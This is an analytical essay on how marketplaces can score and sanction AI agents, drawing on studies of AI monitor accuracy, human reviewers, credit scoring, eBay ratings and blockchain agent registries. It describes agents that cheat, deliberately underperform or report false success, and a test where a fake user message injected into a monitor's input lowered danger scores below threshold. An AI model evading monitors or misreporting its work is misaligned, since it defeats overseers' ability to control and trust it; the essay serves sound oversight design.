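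Suppose a two-hour hold on a harmless agent would cost its firm $50 in delayed orders, and leaving a harmful agent active for those two hours would cost suppliers $950. The hold is worthwhile if the agent has more than a 5% chance of being harmful. A permanent ban on a harmless agent might cost its firm $40,000 in lost business, while a harmful agent that escapes the ban might do $10,000 of damage before somebody stops it another way, so the ban is worthwhile only if the chance of harmfulness is above 80%.

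In the 10,000-agent example, an agent flagged by the score has a 15% chance of being harmful, which is high enough for the hold but far too low for the ban. After a reviewer confirms a violation, the chance is 89% (81 out of 91), which is high enough for both.

The formula can also lead to harsh measures on weak evidence. If an agent that escaped the ban could do $360,000 of damage, the threshold for a ban would drop to 10%. The marketplace would then ban all 585 flagged agents to stop 90. This happens because the formula compares a ban only with doing nothing. If a hold until the review ends would prevent most of the damage, then *h* should include only the extra damage that a ban prevents, and the threshold goes back up. The formula also leaves out whether the firm deserves the penalty, which matters more for a ban than for a two-hour delay.

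*ScopeJudge* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that test computer security and might attack systems outside their assignment. A missed violation means the agent carries out the forbidden action, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person for approval. But many false alarms can lead people to approve everything without looking, so the harm from one false alarm depends on how many others there are. *ScopeJudge* therefore recommends two settings, one that catches as many violations as possible before accuracy falls sharply and a cheaper one that still catches most of them.

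The consequence of a flag can matter as much as the error rate. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector meant to catch an agent just before it leaks information. The detector caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. Only 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. That may be acceptable if each flag sends a single call to a reviewer. But if one flag were enough to stop the agent, it would be stopped in 59% of episodes. The paper concludes that stopping an agent needs a stricter threshold, set for whole episodes.

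### How often automated monitors are wrong

The 90% and 5% in the invented example are close to what good monitors achieve in tests. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. Some of the agents cheated or deliberately underperformed. When set to flag 5% of harmless runs, the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones. METR warns that many of the bad runs came from agents that were told to misbehave and did so quite obviously. An agent that tried to hide what it was doing would probably be harder to catch.

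Other monitors do worse, including those tested in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studies agents that report success on a task they haven't completed. A simple statistical detector that flagged 10% of runs found 72% of these false successes, and half of its flags were right. The best AI judge flagged the same number of runs but found only 13% of the false successes, slightly more than the roughly 10% that random flagging would have found. The paper recommends the detector for choosing which runs people should review, but says neither method is precise enough to use without human review.

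A second automated check can remove most false positives, but it can also cause more dangerous actions to be missed. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which an AI classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks everything the first stage flagged. Together they block 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones. In the invented example, a review likewise removed most wrongful restrictions but let some harmful agents go. The 17% comes from just 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be quite different.

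Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks could be wrong. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier would correctly block about eight of every 10,000 actions and wrongly block 40. Anthropic limits the harm from such errors by telling the agent why it blocked the action and letting it try another way. The agent stops for user input only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The same 0.4% rate would be intolerable if each block suspended the agent for a week.

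The results also depend heavily on the test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment that deliberately used ambiguous tasks, in which authorised and unauthorised actions looked much alike. The automatic mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 20% of the authorised ones. Anthropic's figures come from more ordinary work, so the two sets don't conflict, but disputed sanctions probably include many ambiguous cases.

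Some monitors also can't reach a low false-positive rate at any threshold that flags anything. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if a monitor gives its highest score to 3% of harmless runs, every such threshold will flag at least those 3%. An agent may also be able to influence its own score. Zabolotnii cites a test in which researchers added a fake user message to the text a monitor read. The average danger score for a harmful action fell from 8.1 out of 10 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs dropped below the threshold of 3.

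A second monitor helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), AI scanners mostly agreed with human graders, but one scanner for tool failures could barely tell good runs from bad ones. The paper discusses two ways to combine a pair of scanners. Flagging a run when either scanner flags it catches more violations, while giving more weight to their agreement reduces false positives. A bad scanner would hurt both methods, because it adds false alarms to the first and can block correct flags in the second.

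### How often human reviewers are wrong

The reviewer's 90% and 2% in the invented example are much harder to justify. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They saw one of three summaries of the agent's work and could open the full record. Depending on the summary, they judged 83% to 100% of the correct answers accurately, but only 39% to 65% of the wrong ones. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable.

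If the marketplace's reviewers were as accurate as the participants who saw the middle-ranked summary (who judged 52% of wrong answers and 83% of correct ones correctly), they would confirm violations for 47 of the 90 flagged harmful agents and roughly 80 of the 495 harmless ones. Most restrictions would then be wrong even after human review. The comparison is loose, because the study was very small and checking an answer is different from deciding whether an agent broke a rule. But it suggests a platform should measure its reviewers' errors instead of treating their findings as truth. In a further study with twelve participants, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't make their final judgements noticeably more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than before.

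People do even worse when they have to approve many actions quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers of the coding agent. Partway through each session, an obviously dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission request. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

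Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic mode its default. The testers also knew they were not working on real projects, so their mistakes had little consequence. Clicking through permission requests is also very different from investigating a case. In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when making one larger decision. An adjudicator with half an hour, a full log and the operator's explanation should do better than the testers, though none of these studies tested that.

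Companies that monitor AI agents at scale have people review very few cases. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. At that rate, people would usually review none of the marketplace's 585 flags. Other AI agents often do the first review, so in practice the marketplace might be choosing between acting on the score and relying on an AI reviewer to verify the violation.

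## What has credit scoring shown about errors and gaming?

The tests of AI monitors described so far mostly involved staged misconduct, with little or no money at stake. Consumer credit offers decades of evidence from a system where people have a lot to lose. A credit file is a list of recorded events, such as loans, missed payments and bankruptcies, that a credit bureau collects from lenders and courts. A credit score is a number that a formula computes from the file to predict whether the person will repay. Lenders can act on either: one might refuse anybody with a recent bankruptcy, which resembles a sanction for a verified violation, and another might refuse anybody who scores below 620, which is a threshold on a risk score.

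In credit records, bankruptcies are most like verified violations because a court establishes them. Lenders report missed payments, and often nobody checks these reports unless the borrower objects. Neither event is necessarily misconduct, since medical bills and job losses cause many bankruptcies.

### Errors in the files

In 2012, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, studied how accurate credit reports are. A study associate helped 1,001 people, chosen to match the general public, review 2,968 reports from the national credit bureaus. The participants disputed the errors they found, and the company behind the widely used FICO score then rescored the reports.

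About a quarter of the participants found an error that might affect their score, and a fifth had an error that a bureau corrected. Slightly more than one in ten saw their score change, one in 20 saw it change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, and a 25-point correction would lift somebody from 600 to above a cutoff of 620. The FTC concluded that 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans.

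Many errors therefore had little or no effect on the score, probably because a wrong entry is only one of many inputs. If lenders had turned down every applicant with even one bad entry, more of these errors could have kept someone from getting a loan.

But the participants could find the errors only because the file lists separate events. To show that a score of 640 should be 665, a borrower has to examine the entries behind it and find, say, a loan that belongs to somebody else. Similarly, the operator of an AI agent can't do much with a trust score of 0.392 unless the platform lists the anomalies that produced it.

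The study probably missed many errors in consumers' favour, because participants were looking for mistakes that hurt them. Few people would dispute a file that omits one of their defaults. The results are therefore more informative about false positives than false negatives.

### Thin files

A score based on too few entries can be unreliable even if every entry is accurate. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports on 50 million Americans to study how well a common score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so they checked whether applicants later fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. A marketplace that has banned an agent could similarly look at the agent's conduct on other platforms, if those platforms share their records.

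One measure of a credit score's accuracy is how often it ranks a randomly chosen person who repaid as safer than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The score was right 72% of the time for people with one or two accounts on file and 85% for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Overall, the score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes.

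Better models barely changed the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables. They tried a separate model for each group, then gave the smaller groups more weight in training. About half of the gap came from differences in what credit files contained, such as fewer accounts or more past defaults. The rest was concentrated among people with clean files, whose first default is hard to predict.

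In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender's best estimate for an applicant is a weighted average of the applicant's score and the average for similar applicants. The noisier the score, the less weight it should get. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose agents on the marketplace have an average trust score of 60 out of 100, and two agents score 90. The first has been active for a week, so its score might get a weight of 0.2, which gives an estimate of 66. The second has been active for two years, and a weight of 0.8 gives an estimate of 84. If large orders require an estimate of at least 70, only the second agent can place them, even if the two are equally safe.

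This disadvantage can perpetuate itself, because a person who can't borrow doesn't build the record that would make the next score more accurate. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would close up to half of the gap in mortgage approval rates. A marketplace could let new agents place small orders at first, so they can build a record without putting much money at risk.

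### The cutoff at 620

Scores can also change the behavior of the people who use them. In the 1990s, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released research linking about half of all defaults to borrowers with FICO scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. Lenders came to treat 620 as a dividing line, and the number of mortgages jumps at that score. Borrowers just above the line defaulted more often than those just below it, even though a borrower who scores 621 is almost the same as one who scores 619.

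Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, attribute this to securitization, the bundling of loans for sale to investors. In their account, loans above 620 were easier to sell, and a lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to investigate the borrower because someone else will bear most of the loss. They found the effect only where an investigation could reveal something important about the borrower, and they conclude that securitization weakened subprime lenders' incentive to screen.

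Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, reply that the cutoff came from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidelines for lenders. On this view, lenders screened applicants below 620 more closely because they thought those applicants were riskier, whether or not they planned to sell the loans. The published version of the paper adds that lenders changed their screening at score cutoffs even when the chance of selling the loan stayed the same. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, again found that securitization affected screening, specifically for subprime loans with little documentation, so the disagreement continued.

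In both accounts, the extra defaults arise because lenders check less carefully above the cutoff, so a platform doesn't need to settle this dispute. A similar problem could arise if the marketplace investigated every agent with a risk score above 60 and none below it. Suppose that five of the 100 agents scoring 59 are harmful, and six of the 100 scoring 61. If reviewers catch five of those six, one harmful agent remains active at 61 and five remain at 59, which makes the lower-scoring group more dangerous. Checking a random sample of agents below the threshold would reveal this.

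### Models that stopped working

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, describe a related problem with subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. Investors who bought these loans saw only some of what the lender knew about each borrower. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had a growing incentive to choose borrowers who looked good on the reported facts, even if the unreported facts were bad.

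For example, a lender might know that one of two applicants who both score 680 is about to lose their job. It would probably reject that applicant if it planned to keep the loan, but might not if it planned to sell it. A statistical model fitted to earlier loans would treat 680 as fairly safe, partly because lenders used to reject such applicants. It would underestimate defaults on later loans, even though nobody had falsified a score.

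Something similar could happen with AI agents. If a software company earned a fee for every purchasing agent that met a marketplace's minimum score, it would improve whatever the marketplace measured, such as the rate of failed logins. It would have much less reason to fix an unmeasured fault, such as a tendency to pay fake invoices, so scores would rise even though the agents might be no safer.

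### Cheap and costly signals

In computer science, strategic classification is the study of how to score people who know or can guess the scoring rule and will change their behavior to get a better result. How well this scoring works depends a lot on how hard each signal is to fake.

Suppose the marketplace rewards signs of good conduct with extra access. It could reward either catalogue lookups, at 10 cents' worth of access each, or orders that suppliers confirm, at $1 each. An honest firm's agent normally makes 300 lookups and 30 confirmed orders a month, while a fraudster's agent makes 100 lookups and 10 confirmed orders. Before anyone games the rule, the honest firm would earn $30 worth of access a month and the fraudster $10, whichever signal the marketplace chose.

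*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) assumes that each extra unit of faked activity costs more than the last. In a simple version of its model, *k* extra units cost ½*ak*², where *a* measures how hard the signal is to fake. If each unit earns *b*, the operator keeps adding units until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens at *k* = *b*/*a*. Let *a* be $0.001 for the honest firm's lookups and $1 for its orders. The fraudster's better scripts let it fake both at a tenth of the cost.

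| Signal | Honest firm, before gaming | Fraudster, before gaming | Honest firm, after gaming | Fraudster, after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue lookups | 300 | 100 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Confirmed orders | 30 | 10 | 31 | 20 |

The fraudster now ranks above the honest firm on lookups, but confirmed orders still rank the two correctly. Gaming distorts the lookup ranking only because the fraudster can fake lookups more easily. If both operators could fake them equally easily, each would add the same number and the honest firm would stay ahead.

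The marketplace could still count lookups if it gave them less weight. At 1 cent each, lookups would add 10 to the honest firm's score and 100 to the fraudster's, so the honest firm would lead by 310 to 200. It stays ahead as long as each lookup adds less than about 2.2 cents. A weakness of AGENTCAP's trust score is that lookups count as much towards recovery as any other normal call.

Operators sometimes respond to a score in ways that a platform should welcome. If the marketplace gave points for a hard spending cap, a firm that installed one only to get the points would still be safer.

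### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their approach with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as Kenyan lending apps do when deciding who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to its prediction of a characteristic such as their income.

The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behavior. In randomly assigned weekly challenges, the app offered to pay people for one type of action, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. The revised paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), reports a cost parameter for making calls about 14 times the one for sending texts. In the model above, the same payment per action would therefore produce about 14 times as many extra texts as extra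 calls.

The researchers then compared two scoring rules. The ordinary rule used the behaviors that best predicted a characteristic, such as income, before anyone had a reason to fake them. The robust rule also accounted for how hard each behavior was to fake. To predict income, the ordinary rule subtracted about 0.4 cents for every text sent, while the robust rule subtracted only 0.1 cents. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for phone use that resembled, say, a high earner's. Only some participants saw the formula.

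The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, across all the characteristics tested:

| Scoring rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule's formula increased its error by 23%. Replacing the secret ordinary rule with a disclosed robust one increased error by only 8%. A platform may therefore be able to publish its formula without losing much accuracy if it first works out which signals are easy to fake.

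The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. The average payment was only about $3, so the typical error was larger than the payment, and phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The results with a disclosed formula come from only 252 weekly observations for the ordinary rule and 216 for the robust one. Participants had only a week to find the best way to game each challenge, while a fraudster might spend months and stand to gain far more than $10.

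Many companies instead keep the formula secret and refit it after people adapt. Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated refitting in an example they chose to show how badly it can perform. Refitting took more than a thousand rounds to approach the accuracy the robust rule achieved immediately. When each refit used only the latest round of data, the formula kept switching between a high and a low weight on the easily faked signal.

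A platform might not need a large experiment to estimate what it costs to fake each signal. When experts guessed how Kenyans would respond to payments, the resulting cost estimates were too low overall but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. A marketplace could ask its security staff to make similar guesses, then check a few by paying testers to game the score. The costs would probably differ from those for people, since software can generate lookups or messages almost for free. Signals that require another party's money or cooperation should be harder to fake, though buyers and sellers can collude on fake ratings.

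### When bad records expire

A platform that keeps a list of violations must also decide how long each one counts. US credit bureaus wait ten years to remove a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which cancels most debts in exchange for some of the person's assets. They wait seven years to remove a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which the person repays part of the debt over three to five years. Other countries keep bad credit records for very different periods, from three years for most records in Sweden to 15 years in Brazil.

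Researchers can isolate the effect of the record because its removal date is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on how the person is doing at the time. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, found that removing the record moved the former bankrupts with the best scores past 19% of the population in the score rankings, on average, and raised their credit card limits by about $1,800. The score gains disappeared within a year. By 18 months, their scores were lower than their original, complete files predicted, and people whose records had been removed later missed more payments too. Musto concludes that removing the information led lenders to give them too much credit.

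*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) found similar benefits at first but no later harm. It compared Chapter 13 filers, whose records disappeared after seven years, with Chapter 7 filers, whose records remained. Removal immediately raised scores by 9 points, and after three years it had raised card limits by $1,328. This study is probably the better guide to the long-term effects because its credit data cover about 300,000 people and it compares bankruptcy filers with each other. Musto's main long-term test included fewer than 3,000 people whose record was removed and compared them with people who had no such record.

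The old bankruptcies still helped predict who would fall behind on a credit card. Among people with similar earlier scores, those with a recently removed bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to do so within three years than people who had never filed, whose rate was 19.3%. But the removed records did not help predict whether somebody would keep a job, and removing them had little effect on employment or earnings.

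How long a record remains useful therefore depends on what it is used to predict. If a purchasing agent exceeded its spending limit eight months ago, the marketplace might reasonably keep that limit low, but the breach would be a much weaker reason to restrict the agent's messages to suppliers.

Ignoring useful information can cost society fairly little. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that, in car lending, removing bankruptcy records transfers about $19 million a year to people with past bankruptcies at a cost to society of about $598,000, or roughly three cents per dollar transferred. The harm could be much greater for AI agents if the violation removed from the record was a fraud that the operator intended to repeat.

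Setting a date for a record to expire can also affect behavior before that date. Musto suggests that recent bankrupts may handle credit carefully because they know that lenders will eventually see their good record without the bankruptcy. But people may also be more willing to file for bankruptcy if they know that the record will disappear. Similarly, an operator could commit a profitable violation and then behave well until the record of it expires. Gradually reducing a violation's weight would avoid a sudden jump in trust, but a patient operator could still wait for the weight to fall.

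### From borrowers to AI agents

Credit scorers can learn from millions of loans with a clearly defined outcome, such as whether the borrower falls 90 days behind on payments within 24 months. Agent platforms have fewer confirmed cases and a less clearly defined outcome to predict.

Agents also change faster than most borrowers. If a developer updated an agent's underlying model every two months, it would change 12 times in the 24 months that Blattner and Nelson used to observe defaults. The mortgage models became unreliable as lenders' incentives shifted over several years, but an update to an agent's underlying model could change the behavior of thousands of agents in a day.

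Agents are easier to test than loan applicants, however. A lender can't ask an applicant to take out practice loans, but the marketplace could add evidence to a new agent's thin file by running it through 50 test orders in an afternoon. The tests would help only if the agent behaved the same way with real money and the operator didn't submit a safer version for testing.

The marketplace would also have to decide what to do with an agent's record after each update. If it deleted the record, most agents would always have thin files, and an operator could escape a bad record by updating. If it kept everything, agents would lose access for faults that developers had already fixed. A reasonable compromise would be to tie each violation to its cause. A firm's failure to protect its passwords would stay on record through every update, while a violation caused by a model misreading currencies would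 expire once the new version passed a currency test.

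## What have online reputation systems shown?

Online marketplaces rely more on opinions than credit bureaus do, which mostly collect facts that someone can check, such as a missed payment. After a sale, the buyer and seller rate each other, the site turns the ratings into a score, and later traders use it to decide whom to deal with. A seller with a bad score loses business even if the site's staff never look at the case. These ratings come from people who may gain or lose by what they report, whereas AGENTCAP's trust score comes from monitoring software.

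Until spring 2007, eBay let both sides rate a transaction as positive, neutral or negative. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) explains that a trader's score was the number of different traders who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. A seller with positive ratings from 200 traders and negative ratings from four scored 196. eBay counted negative ratings without checking whether the complaints were fair. It removed a rating only if a court ordered it to, the buyer hadn't paid, or both sides agreed to withdraw the rating.

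A platform can also use ratings to control access directly. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose this for AI agents that write and check software, giving more data and tools to agents with better reputations. They would keep a separate record for each kind of work, so 500 debugging jobs would not qualify an agent to audit the security of a contract handling $10 million. eBay's score, by contrast, counted purchases as much as sales, so a new seller could build a good score by buying cheap items.

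### The cost of a first bad rating

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time. A seller's weekly sales grew by 5% on average before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards, even though nobody had investigated the allegation. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would fall to 43 instead of rising to 163.

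A seller's later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. An earlier version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* suggests that sellers with damaged reputations make less effort because they have less to protect. If so, the penalty made some sellers worse. But buyers may also complain more readily once they see that someone else has.

Sellers with low reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and they received more negative ratings than usual just before they left. Bad ratings may have driven them out, or they may have already decided to leave and stopped bothering to ship on time. In the second case, the threat of another bad rating would not have deterred them. Similarly, an operator who plans to shut down an AI agent next week has little reason to care about the agent's rating.

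### Retaliation

Bolton and colleagues studied about 700,000 eBay transactions and found that many sellers waited for the buyer's rating before giving their own. Sellers rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them, but only 51% of those who hadn't. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.88 when the seller rated last and 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so in less than a day.

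The threat of retaliation probably kept many unhappy buyers quiet. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions. Yet in a sample from the US site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. Reciprocity also put more good transactions on record, because a seller's positive rating could prompt the buyer to leave one in return.

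One remedy is to hide the ratings until both sides have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for software jobs, introduced this in May 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from an average of 0.62 over the previous 15 months to 0.21 over the next 21 months. However, average ratings barely changed, and programmers received fewer ratings.

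eBay chose a different remedy in 2007. It kept the old ratings but let buyers add detailed ratings of the seller, which the seller could not answer in kind. Bolton and colleagues had tested both designs in laboratory markets, and they conclude that limiting retaliation can produce more accurate information, more trust and more efficient trade. The main risk is that fewer people bother to leave ratings. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rated, sellers reported receiving feedback on about 41% of transactions, compared with roughly 70% on eBay.

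Retaliation is also a problem for a marketplace that acts only on verified violations, because investigations often start with a complaint. A small supplier that depends on a firm's orders may not complain when the firm's purchasing agent breaks a rule, and the marketplace then has no case to investigate, however careful its adjudicators are.

### Inflated and bought ratings

Ratings can also drift upwards without threats. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) show that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose over time in five online marketplaces. Because sellers may have improved, the researchers used detailed transaction data from one of the marketplaces to try to separate better service from more generous rating. In a working-paper version of the study, they attribute at least 35–45% of the increase to buyers' lower standards.

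Their explanation is that raters don't want to harm the person they are rating. A client who thinks a worker will lose jobs over a below-average rating leaves an above-average one. That raises the average, so the next client has to leave an even higher rating to avoid doing harm. The working paper also describes a natural test of this idea. Raters were candid when the site collected feedback privately, but ratings began to rise when it suddenly made the feedback public.

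Rating inflation makes a fixed threshold more lenient. Suppose the marketplace from the earlier sections suspends any agent with an average rating below 80 out of 100, and suppliers gradually become eight points more generous. An agent whose conduct once earned 75 now gets 83 and keeps its access. The marketplace could instead suspend the lowest-rated 5% of agents, but that would penalise some agents even if they all behaved well. Ranking also fails if most scores are the same. In one of Bolton and colleagues' eBay samples, 67% of the users with any feedback had a perfect record.

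Some sellers buy good ratings. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups, usually by refunding the purchase price after a five-star review. The sellers' ratings improved briefly, and the fake reviews had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that these sellers were mostly promoting poor products rather than good ones that needed their first customers.

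Buying 40 five-star reviews this way for a $25 product would cost the seller up to $1,000 in refunds. The seller would also need 40 people with Amazon accounts who are willing to lie.

### Coming back under a new name

A seller with a bad score can close the account and open another. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that if new identities are free, no penalty can be worse than the treatment newcomers get, because anyone who faces a worse one will return as a newcomer. A community that fully trusts newcomers lets offenders escape penalties this way, so to deter misconduct it has to treat all newcomers with suspicion, including the honest ones.

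Suppose an established purchasing agent is worth $100 a month to its firm, a newcomer with restricted access is worth $20 a month, and one fraud brings in $400. After a fraud, the firm registers the agent again as a newcomer and loses $80 a month until the restrictions end. The fraud is profitable if the restrictions last four months, because the firm loses only $320, but not if they last six months, because it loses $480. However, six months of restrictions also cost every honest newcomer $480. With 1,000 honest newcomers a year, the policy costs them $480,000 even if it prevents every fraud.

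Friedman and Resnick prove that, in their model, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers until they have built a good record. An entry fee would let the marketplace trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out firms that expect to earn little. They also discuss free identities that each person can obtain only once. A trusted body would have to check that nobody gets two, though it might not have to reveal who holds which identity.

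A record of verified violations is just as vulnerable to whitewashing. On Johnson's ladder of sanctions, for example, an operator who registers a new identity after each offence never faces more than the first-offence penalty. Better evidence doesn't prevent this, because the findings stay with the abandoned identities. A marketplace that requires a company registration and a bank account makes both kinds of record harder to escape.

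### Ratings of AI agents on public blockchains

Some AI agents already trade in places where a new identity costs almost nothing. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 until 13 May. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. Most agents were placeholders, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

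A stored rating consists mainly of a number and two free-text tags that describe what the number measures. If a reviewer withdraws a rating, the registry marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it. A separate file outside the blockchain can hold details such as proof of payment. The registry doesn't require or check this proof, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no proof of payment and no link to a task.

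The registry sets no common scale either. Some reviewers score out of 5, others out of 100, and a few enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry has no official overall score. Software that consults it chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and the registry returns the average.

An agent's owner can't rate it, but the owner can get around this rule by sending money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there. To look for such schemes, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first put money into each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings:

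| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no ratings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 122,798 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Across all three, about 28,400 of the 34,500 rated agents, or 82%, would have no ratings left.

A shared funder doesn't prove fraud, since an honest company could fund many reviewers' wallets from one account. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), which rules out only some innocent explanations. But the reviewers' behavior is also suspicious. The largest groups moved through long lists of agents giving the same scores and tags, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. Even if some of these reviewers were honest automated testers, the number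 of ratings would greatly overstate how many independent customers an agent had.

Fake ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Among the agents that kept at least one rating, the flagged reviewers had raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain agent's score by about nine. If a platform restricted agents with low scores, a competitor could use fake ratings to get an honest agent restricted.

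### How cheaply a rating crosses a threshold

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, cite a finding from the same measurements that one top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on all three blockchains. The finding applies to tags that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100.

An agent with *n* ratings that average *m* needs *n*(90 − *m*)/10 more ratings of 100, rounded up, to bring its average to 90. An agent with two ratings that average 86 needs one more, and an agent with 100 ratings and the same average needs 40. The higher number adds little protection on Base, where the median cost of submitting a rating was $0.0027. At that price, 40 ratings would cost about 11 cents, compared with up to $1,000 for the 40 Amazon reviews.

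The registry also accepts ratings far outside any sensible scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median or a trimmed average instead. The median would stop this attack, but an attacker could still move it by submitting about as many ratings as the agent already had. For an agent with 100 honest ratings, that would cost around 27 cents on Base.

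Xiong and colleagues therefore also want to tie ratings to verified transactions and make influence more expensive as more money depends on the score. The standard's specification lists fake reviewers as a risk and leaves filtering them to outside services, but the services meant to rate reviewers didn't exist yet. Little money was at stake when Xiong and colleagues took their measurements. The median agent on Base whose payments they could trace had received only $0.70. Manipulation may become more sophisticated if these scores start to control larger payments.

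Zhang and colleagues propose limiting how much a client can lose to a fake reputation. In their system, each agent sets a monetary limit on how much it trusts others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough capacity connects the payer to the recipient. Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a fraudster. Even if the fraudster creates 1,000 fake identities that extend millions of dollars of trust to one another, it can put at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at any one time. A negative rating uses up the trust behind the payment, while a positive or neutral one frees it for later payments.

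The limit held in simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities. The system still depends on a set of agents that everyone trusts from the beginning, and a new provider pays one of them to get its first connection, much as it would pay Friedman and Resnick's entry fee. The fraudster can also keep the $20, so the system contains fraud better than it deters it.

### When a good reputation makes betrayal pay

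An agent can also misuse a reputation it earned honestly. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose clients entrust it with more business as its reputation improves and its record gets longer. In each period, the agent can do the work and collect a fee, or steal part of what clients entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation. As its reputation improves, the agent would lose more future income by stealing, but it could also steal more.

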